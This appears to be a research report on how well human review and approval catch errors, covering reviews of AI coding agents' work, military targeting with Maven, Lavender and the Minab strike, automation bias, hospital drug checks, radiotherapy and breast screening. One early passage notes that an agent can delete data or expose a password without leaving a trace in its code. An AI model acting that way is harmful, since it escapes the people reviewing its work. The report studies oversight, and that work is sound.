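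If these proportions hold for the whole collection, developers rejected about 13% of the agents' requests over a visible fault and improved another 10% before merging. Review therefore changed the outcome for nearly a quarter of requests. However, automated tests had exposed some of those faults, and reviewers' own corrections mostly concerned missing tests, configuration and house style rather than whether the code worked.

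No one can tell from the other 79.1% how much scrutiny the code received. A developer who reads a sound change for half an hour and merges it without comment leaves the same record as one who merges it without opening it. The researchers did not measure review time or check the merged code for defects that reviewers had missed. The label "human-reviewed" is also imprecise, because a third of the rejections they read had neither comments nor failed tests.

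It is also unclear whether developers neglect agents' code in particular. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests and found recorded human participation in only 16%. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of those written by people, so much of the low participation is normal for open-source projects.

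The number of comments is also a poor measure of scrutiny. Agents' requests are merged faster, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found less discussion of them, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from four of the five agents it covered drew more comments than people's requests did. In projects with both kinds of request, Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on people's work, so a busy discussion may consist largely of someone telling the agent what to do next. *3100 Opinions* also found that the only person to examine an agent's request was often the one who had given the agent the task, so nobody with a fresh view of the task had looked at it.

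### Failures of attention and failures of evidence

A miss is a failure of attention only if a careful reader could have caught the error from what was on the screen. Anthropic's testers could have, because the danger was in the text of the prompt. Some may have noticed it and not cared, but a longer explanation would have helped few of them. In Grigorev's case the evidence was missing, because even a careful reader could not have told from the destroy command that the state file had changed.

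People who work with agents often lack the evidence they need to review an action. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see, such as outputs, changed files and logs, and are often unsure how an agent uses data or makes decisions. As a result, they can consider every approval request carefully and still have no basis for refusing a bad one.

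The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* are an intermediate case. People could see both the requirements and the code, but most had no decisive evidence of a defect until they thought of the right test. Thinking of it required both attention and an idea of what might be wrong.

People can miss errors even when they are paying attention and have the material in front of them. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when it runs. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English did not help overall. The programmers had no stream of prompts to tire them and knew exactly what to examine, so the remaining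 problem was the difficulty of the judgment.

### Review afterwards compared with approval beforehand

These experiments can't show whether people notice more bad actions before or after the act, because none of them put the same error to people at both points. Reviewers after the act caught 39% of the silent defects and 54% of Magentic-UI's wrong answers, although both were hard to spot. Anthropic's testers, who were asked beforehand, refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. That comparison favors later review, but Yan's participants also approved actions beforehand and blocked 59.6% of the bad ones.

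How people understood their job fits the results better. The reviewers and Yan's participants knew that judging the agent's work was part of their task, whereas for Anthropic's testers the dangerous command interrupted something else they were doing. Review after the act usually has this advantage because the developer has set aside time for it, can run the program and sees the changes together. An approval gate could in principle offer the same conditions, but not if the developer has to approve actions dozens of times a day.

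Reviewers also work from a record of what the agent changed, which omits some of what it did. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose a password by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the finished code. For actions like these, human review is useful only beforehand, unless someone also examines a log of what the agent did. Only 20% of the developers in their survey kept or audited such logs.

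Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving agents' actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). Heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained.

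People reported these habits themselves, and an action approved without close review may well be harmless. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of an agent's changes, were less likely to approve without close review any destructive commands, access to secrets or changes to live systems. They may be more cautious people. Another explanation, suggested by Wu and colleagues, is that a diff gives an approver something concrete to check.

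## Military targeting: can the person who authorizes a strike see errors made earlier?

An officer who authorizes an air strike works from a file compiled by other people and, increasingly, by software. Unlike a programmer, who can see what an agent changed by reading a diff, the officer may have no view of the target site beyond that file. Whether the officer can catch an error depends on when it was introduced and whether any information available to the officer would reveal it.

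### The targeting cycle and the Maven Smart System

US doctrine divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, the choice of weapons, approval, the mission and an assessment of the results. Target development includes two checks. In vetting, intelligence analysts check whether the information about a target is accurate. In validation, staff check whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, and estimate how many civilians an attack might harm.

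These steps can take months or years for a known building. When a target appears suddenly, such as a missile launcher on a road, they may have to be completed in minutes.

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and put a yellow box around possible targets. A user selects one, and the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or missiles that could hit it. The user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch its effects. Analysts can also question Maven's large language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, in ordinary English.

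| Stage | What the person has to go on | Time | What Maven does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Images, intercepts and reports on the site | Years for a building, minutes for a vehicle | Labels objects and suggests targets |
| Choice of weapon | A ranked list of options | Days in the planned cycle, minutes if urgent | Proposes and ranks the options |
| Authorization | The target file, legal advice and a civilian-harm estimate | Hours to seconds | Displays the target and passes on the order |
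| Execution | Live video, or nothing if the weapon flies to set coordinates | The weapon's flight time | Displays the available feeds |
| Review | Images of the damage and later intelligence | Days to months | Displays the available feeds |

By collecting data, such software could let the people who check targets spend far longer on each one. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analyzing it. But commanders can also use the saved time to strike more targets, and in Iran they did. The US military struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The total reached 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*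 (Harper, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

A targeting officer told the journalist Katrina Manson that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it (*AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Bloomberg, 2024). This rare figure for the time per target works out to 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. Manson also reported that Army analysts identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The reviewers therefore had many wrong labels to correct and less time to correct each one. CSIS writes that Maven has improved a great deal since then and that it speeds up decisions without loss of rigor. CSIS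 gives figures for the speed but no error rates.

Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems that people had to move information between by hand. Merging them saves hours and removes copying mistakes. It may also remove an accidental safeguard, because when records in two systems conflicted about a building, someone had a reason to ask why. With one shared screen, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all see the same outdated entry.

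### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media counted 168 dead, most of them children (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). A July letter from Senate Democrats cites reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Pentagon planned to withhold its investigation until after the November midterm elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the decision behind the strike comes from anonymous officials.

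The missile seems to have hit the building it was aimed at. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. It rejected the explanations that the missile had strayed or that the damage had spilled over from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. According to Just Security, the core finding of a preliminary US inquiry was that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had an outdated code for the target, which also suggests that the error was in selecting the target.

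The school had once stood inside the compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school also had a website and was active on social media. People had at least five chances to notice the mistake or learn from it.

| When | What someone could have noticed | What happened |
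|---|---|---|
| From 2016 at the latest | A new wall and a separate entrance | The site stayed on the target list |
| 2019 | Changes at the site, which an analyst did notice | The analyst's note was in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Shortly before the war | Warnings that the intelligence was years old | Commanders approved the targets anyway |
| 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Differences between old and recent images | It is unclear whether anyone compared them |
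| After the strike | The cause of the error | Commanders did not order the usual full intelligence review |

The Los Angeles Times reported the analyst's note, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes that report. A vetting step that might have revealed the note was optional. In a second U.S. Senate (2026) letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the school stayed on the list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should be removed. Someone had therefore caught the error at the selection stage, seven years early, but the correction did not reach the people who used the list.

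The commanders who approved the strike probably never saw that note, but they had a more general warning. CNN's sources said senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Two sources told CNN that the officers ignored the warnings for "expediency", because they wanted targets ready for the start of the war. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

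These explanations are compatible. Nobody could tell from a general warning which entry was a school, so studying the approval request closely might not have saved it. But a commander could have sent every old entry back for checking. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare a building's file with recent images and public records, checking a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or 25 hours each for 20 analysts. Real vetting may take much longer, but most buildings don't move, so staff could have done the work in the years before the war. The pace of the campaign explains why nobody wanted a delay in February, but not why the entry was still wrong.

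Human reviewers also look over planned targets in the last day or two before a strike, according to former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for computer vision to compare images of the site pixel by pixel. But a reviewer with only the outdated file would have had little reason to ask for this comparison, the best tool for revealing the error.

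Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. Albergotti's sources blame the people who build target lists over decades, and say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators considered whether AI models or other data tools were at fault, but its sources doubted that new technology had caused the mistake. It also reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude and Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. All of this could be true if analysts listed the site years ago and software later ranked it for attack. In that case AI did not create the error but may have caused it to lead to a strike sooner. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target,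 and the answer would settle much of this disagreement.

Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search turned up the school. That is plausible for a program set up to compare each target with current images and public listings, but a program that ranks entries from an old database would repeat the database's error.

The review after the strike began quickly and then stalled. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant intelligence, but by early July nobody had asked them to. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage. Central Command was still striking targets in Iran,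 but it let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Review could have led someone to check other old entries before the next strike.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

The Kabul drone strike shows how people can make a fatal mistake without AI selecting the target, even when they watch it for hours. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces had intelligence that another attack was coming and might involve a white Toyota Corolla. A drone team followed one such car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The team saw him and others load containers of water and mistook them for explosives. After he pulled into the courtyard of his home, the team fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians.

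The team made its error when it linked Ahmadi's car to the plot, and everything it saw afterwards seemed to confirm the link. Little of this was real evidence, because the Corolla is one of the most common cars in Kabul and an aid worker may make several stops and carry heavy containers on any working day. Behavior helps to identify an attacker only if attackers are more likely than other people to show it, and a team that has already decided who the driver is may not check this.

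In November 2021, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented his review of the strike. He found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication failures. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, which he told reporters was easy to miss unless you were looking for it. CNN had reported that the CIA warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit.

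The person who authorized this strike had much that the commanders at Minab lacked, including live video and most of a day. Ahmadi's case therefore suggests that slower decisions or a view of the target would not be enough. The team needed someone with a different starting assumption. Said's first recommendation was close to that. He called for procedures to reduce confirmation bias, such as a "red team" whose job is to challenge the conclusion. He also recommended that everyone involved share more of what they know during a mission, and that the military review how it checks for civilians before a strike.

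The Pentagon built these ideas into a wider plan in 2022, with new staff to reduce civilian harm and to question assumptions during targeting. By the time of the Minab strike, it had cut its civilian-harm teams by 90%, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Finding schools near military sites is the sort of work these teams did while planners were still preparing the targets, though nobody can say whether a full team would have found the one in Minab.

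### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system in which people approved names that a machine had selected. His article *‘Lavender’*, published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and on the Hebrew site Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a program called Lavender had scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

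According to these officers, the army approved wide use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% were right. From then on, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a bombing. They mainly confirmed that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

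If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours. The check could catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake. The officers described other kinds of mistake, in which the program marked a male police officer, a relative of a militant, or a man who had been given a militant's old phone. The check would catch almost none of these, however alert the officer doing it was.

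By this account, two earlier human decisions mattered more than the approval of a strike, because each affected thousands of people and an approval affected one household. Someone chose the score above which a person counted as a militant, and the officers said that lowering it produced more targets. Someone also accepted an error rate of one in ten after seeing the results of the sample.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions of international law. Even if analysts were required to do this, officers could still have spent 20 seconds on a name. Timing records for individual decisions would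 show how long they spent, but the military has not published any.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Shabibi (2026) used the US campaign in Somalia to test whether military AI makes strikes more accurate, as its supporters often say. The analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, was for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. Civilian harm increased after Maven's early models reached Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used, in December 2017, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

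The increase does not show that Maven caused the deaths. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used its algorithms is still classified. Outsiders who cannot tell which Somali strikes used them can only compare the periods before and after Maven, and other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the rules on protecting civilians. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019.

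When the number of strikes increases, total civilian deaths can rise even if deaths per strike fall. If 30 strikes kill 15 civilians one year and 60 strikes kill 24 the next, deaths rise by 60% while deaths per strike fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Comparing deaths per strike would account for the increase in strikes but not for the looser rules. To separate Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. Until the military releases such records, the analysis gives good reason to doubt that Maven's early years prove greater precision, but it is weak evidence that the software made things worse.

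Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* describes one strike in more detail. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, a farm laborer named Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were on their way home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the commander had to judge separately, in the middle of a raid, whether the people in it were a threat. Better detection can require a commander to make more of these judgments without providing any more information about who is inside.

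### Experiments on deferring to a machine

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to advice of this kind in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either more or less thoroughly tested.

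Participants who knew the least about AI tended slightly to distrust the machine. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this automation bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Participants' responses also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were, and how competent the researchers said the adviser was. Harper reports that the number of military Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. This growth makes the result concerning, because short training could move people from distrust to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public, and an officer's knowledge of aircraft or of the local area may matter more than knowledge of AI.

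In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then had to say which marking one of the images had carried and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answers. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgment in most cases, although the researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% after the robot's advice.

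A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did that and still deferred to the machine. However, they had little evidence to support their own view because they could not look at the image again. An officer with time to reopen the video or call another analyst is in a stronger position. The participants were also not soldiers, and their decisions put no lives at risk.

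A friendly-fire incident gives some idea of how trained crews behave. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment, so they had little contact with units that might have identified the plane correctly. The inquiry also criticized their training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis defense system in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), and argued that each service's training and doctrine affect how much its operators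 defer to the machine. Serving personnel can therefore have the weakness found in the experiments, but an armed force has some control over how serious it becomes.

### Strikes that people stopped

Commanders can reply that these cases are all failures and that legal review and final approval do stop other strikes. Military experts told Albergotti that if anyone had identified the Minab site as a school, it would have come off the target list. According to the 9/11 Commission, senior US officials decided against firing cruise missiles at Osama bin Laden in Kandahar in December 1998, partly because they feared killing civilians. In June 2019, President Trump called off strikes on Iran, by his own account ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him about 150 people would die. The Israeli military has released video of attacks it abandoned after crews saw children near the target.

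These examples show that approvers can refuse and sometimes do. In each one, the approver already had the decisive fact. Trump had an estimate of how many people would die and judged it disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He did not discover an error in the estimate or in the choice of targets. Final approval is well suited to deciding whether a known harm is acceptable, but much less suited to discovering that the description of a building is ten years out of date.

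More layers of review do not solve that problem if they all use the same records. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav military supply agency a few hundred meters away. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that the method used to locate the agency was badly flawed, and that none of the databases for checking targets had the embassy's new location, although it had moved three years earlier. Nobody in the review process caught either mistake. One intelligence officer questioned the target and telephoned colleagues, but the doubt never reached the right person and the strike went ahead. An outdated database and a doubt that did not reach the right person were also present at Minab, 27 years later.

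At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure human control over decisions that AI has helped to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Many people understand Directive 3000.09 as requiring only that a person decide. Such a rule would not have prevented the attack on Minab, because commanders authorized it.

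The public record is probably unfair to commanders in one respect, because journalists and inspectors investigate strikes that kill civilians, while a strike that a lawyer stopped usually gets no news coverage. The US military could correct this by publishing how many proposed targets its reviewers reject, at which stage and for what reason. Targets that lawyers removed because a building had changed use would be direct evidence that reviewers find old errors, while strikes that commanders refused because they expected too many civilian deaths would show restraint but not an ability to notice errors in the target file.

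## Hospitals: which stage's checks catch the most errors?

Hospitals, unlike the US military, have published counts of how many errors staff make at each stage and how many are caught in time. The best-known count comes from two Boston teaching hospitals in 1993. Over six months, trained nurses visited 11 wards and intensive care units at least once a day, asked staff about drug errors and read every patient's chart. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) traced the errors through four stages: a physician orders a drug, a clerk or nurse copies the order onto the medication sheet, the pharmacy dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. The study counted only errors that injured a patient or could have.

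| Stage where the error occurred | Errors | Stopped in time | Injured a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 (48%) | 41 (32%) |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 (33%) | 2 (5%) |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) | 4 (11%) |
| Administration | 126 | 2 (2%) | 40 (32%) |

The remaining errors got through but happened to do no harm.

### Why errors at the bedside get through

Checks late in the process caught the most errors. The table's rows show where errors began, not where someone caught them. Nurses made 86% of all the interceptions and pharmacists 12%. Of the 63 intercepted errors that physicians had made early, at the ordering stage, nurses stopped 55.

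Several people can catch a bad order before it reaches the patient, but a nurse who draws up the wrong dose usually works alone, with no later check. Staff intercepted 35 of the 50 wrong doses that physicians ordered, but only two of the 34 that arose at the bedside.

The pharmacist's check is the authorization step for a drug order, and it stopped only eight of the 130 ordering errors. This count understates what pharmacists could do, because nurses may have stopped some bad orders first. But some pharmacists also could not see laboratory results or details of the patient's condition that would have shown an order was improper, and pharmacists knew of an allergy only if someone had noted it in the orders.

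Nurses missed some clear errors even though they had the patient in front of them. Physicians wrote 15 orders for drugs to which the patient had a recorded allergy. Nurses stopped ten of these orders and gave the drug in the other five. At one of the hospitals, up to six people could record an allergy, in different parts of the chart. Physicians there sometimes ordered a drug directly below a note that the patient was allergic to it.

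Leape and colleagues counted an error at every stage where someone could have prevented it, which affects the bedside figures. An overdose that a physician ordered and a patient received counted as three errors. The companion paper, Bates and colleagues' *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), attributed 56% of the errors behind preventable injuries to ordering and 34% to administration. There were 70 preventable injuries, and 34% of 70 is about 24, but the table has 40 harmful errors at the bedside. Many of those 40 were probably failures to catch someone else's mistake.

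The investigators also could not find errors that nobody noticed and that left no trace in the chart. Someone must notice an error to intercept it, but a nurse who misreads a label may never know. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a review of studies in which observers watched nurses at work, put the median error rate at 10.5% of doses, excluding doses given at the wrong time. The true interception rates in Boston were therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

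The share of errors caught at each stage also varies a great deal between hospitals. *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events* reports that staff on children's wards in an Ethiopian hospital stopped only 20 of 235 ordering errors, or 8.5%. None of those 20 was stopped at the bedside, yet nurses there stopped 15 of the 21 dispensing errors. This may be because they compared the drug with the order, which exposes a pharmacy's mistake but not a physician's. *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients* reports that staff in Japan intercepted 12% of the errors that could have caused an injury but did not. The Boston figure of 48% describes only two teaching hospitals in 1993.

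### Warnings to the person who orders the drug

Prescribing software can warn a physician before anyone else relies on the order. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 such alerts and found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they studied to be appropriate, ranging from 12% for warnings about patients' kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings.

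By these figures, physicians rightly overrode roughly 28 of every 100 alerts and wrongly overrode 25. Many of the warnings were not worth following, so a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. But physicians who get used to overriding allergy alerts may also override the kidney alerts, which usually deserve attention.

A hospital can respond by making a warning harder to dismiss. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the hospital's standard practice or to a "nearly hard stop", an alert that essentially prevented them from prescribing the two drugs together. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), on the US government patient-safety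 site AHRQ PSNet, summarizes the trial.

The stop made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. They did not reorder it within ten minutes after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited for a drug they needed, though none of them came to harm.

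Clinicians in the hard-stop group received 194 alerts and did not reorder the drug after 111 of them, compared with about 26 expected at the control group's rate. The stop therefore changed roughly 85 decisions and caused one known delay for every 21 of them. That might be worthwhile if the changes prevented several serious bleeds, but not if physicians were already watching those patients closely. The trial's main measure, whether clinicians reordered the drug, doesn't show which was the case.

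### Barcodes and second nurses

Since almost nobody catches a bedside error by chance, hospitals have added checks there. In one, the nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the electronic order. In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), Eric Poon and colleagues studied such a system as an American teaching hospital introduced it. Errors other than bad timing affected 11.5% of doses on wards without the system and 6.8% on wards with it. Errors that could have injured a patient fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%.

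The researchers compared wards before and after the change rather than assigning them at random, so other improvements may have contributed. The system also introduced electronic records, so staff no longer copied orders by hand. Still, the fall is large, and it came at the stage where the Boston hospitals had caught almost nothing. Scanning cannot catch a mistake in the order itself. If the physician ordered ten times the right dose, the scan will confirm that the nurse has that dose ready.

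The other common safeguard is a check by a second nurse, which children's hospitals have required for decades. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues tested the practice in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards, recorded how each double-check went, and compared the doses with patients' records. A separate reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked identified the errors.

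Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses nearly always complied. But in 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the calculated dose. Only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Where policy required double-checking, the checks had no measurable association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses.

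Double-checks had better results when nurses chose to do them. Policy left the decision to nurses for 1,577 doses, and they asked for a second check on 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the rest, and the errors that did occur were less serious. Nurses may have asked when something worried them, which would give the second nurse a specific question to answer. More careful nurses may also have asked more often, in which case the check explains less of the difference.

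The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence would have made the required checks work. Independence still makes sense, because a nurse who is told the dose is five milliliters tends to look for five milliliters. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before hearing what the first nurse concluded.

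### What each radiotherapy check could catch

Radiotherapy departments check a treatment many times before and during it, so researchers can study what each check adds to the others. *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, a 2012 paper by Ford, Terezakis and colleagues, examined 4,407 incidents that staff at two clinics had reported over four years. None had harmed a patient, but 292 could have been severe. The researchers assessed which of 15 common checks could have detected each of those 292 incidents and each of 30 minor ones.

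The best single check was a physicist's review of the treatment plan before the first session, which could have caught 63% of the incidents. Every other check could have caught less than half. The review and six other checks together could have caught 97%, and adding more checks brought no improvement.

Some checks added almost nothing to the total. One was a popular test for intensity-modulated radiotherapy. Staff run the plan on the machine without the patient and measure the radiation to see whether the machine delivers what the plan specifies. Like the barcode scanner, the test will pass a wrong plan if the machine delivers it accurately.

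These percentages are upper limits, because Ford and colleagues counted what a check could have revealed to someone who did it properly. The incidents also came from voluntary reports, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. Tests of what reviewers actually find give lower figures for some checks. Physicians at chart rounds, meetings where colleagues go over each other's plans, missed 45% of simulated errors in a study cited by *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*. Physicists' plan checks did better, catching 67% of 113 errors in a study cited by *Development and validation of a checklist*, which is close to Ford's estimate of what was possible.

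Software now draws the radiotherapy target and produces the whole plan, leaving a person to enter a few numbers at the start. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later review would catch mistakes in those numbers. They had an AI system plan treatment for 20 prostate patients and entered wrong values for five. Some had a prescribed dose of 66 gray, the unit of radiation dose, instead of 60. Four had a 3-millimeter margin around the target, which allows for movement and small positioning errors, where the clinic's rules required 4 to 6 millimeters.

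Five physicists then reviewed the plans without seeing the form with the original entries. They caught 80% of the wrong doses and never rejected a correct one. Two of them did not check margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins, so a margin flag from the physicist who flagged 14 was weak evidence of an error.

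The physicists could compare the dose with a written rule, but they had to measure the margin, a three-dimensional shape, by hand. The plans also looked acceptable because the software had calculated the dose to the incorrect target it was given. When measured against the correct target, the typical minimum dose to the prostate fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the required 57. Adding a reference outline to the images did not help.

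The study covered only five physicists from one institution and few errors, so its percentages are rough. As a remedy, Court and colleagues are changing the entry form to fill in each clinic's standard margins and warn anyone who alters them. The check then happens while the person still knows which number they meant to enter.

### Three places for AI in breast screening

Breast screening is better for comparing placements because researchers have put AI at several points in the same process. In many European programs, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Only about six women in 1,000 have a cancer to find, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare.

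In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI scored each scan for risk, and the program assigned two radiologists to read the riskiest scans and one to read the rest. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The trial randomly assigned its 105,934 participants to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%.

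Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent more harm, because screening also finds tumors that would never have made anyone ill. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, in the latest analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that halving the readings for most women did not lead to more missed cancers.

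With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have surfaced after that interval or never. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also could not show how much of the benefit came from assigning readers by risk and how much from marking suspicious findings, because the AI did both.

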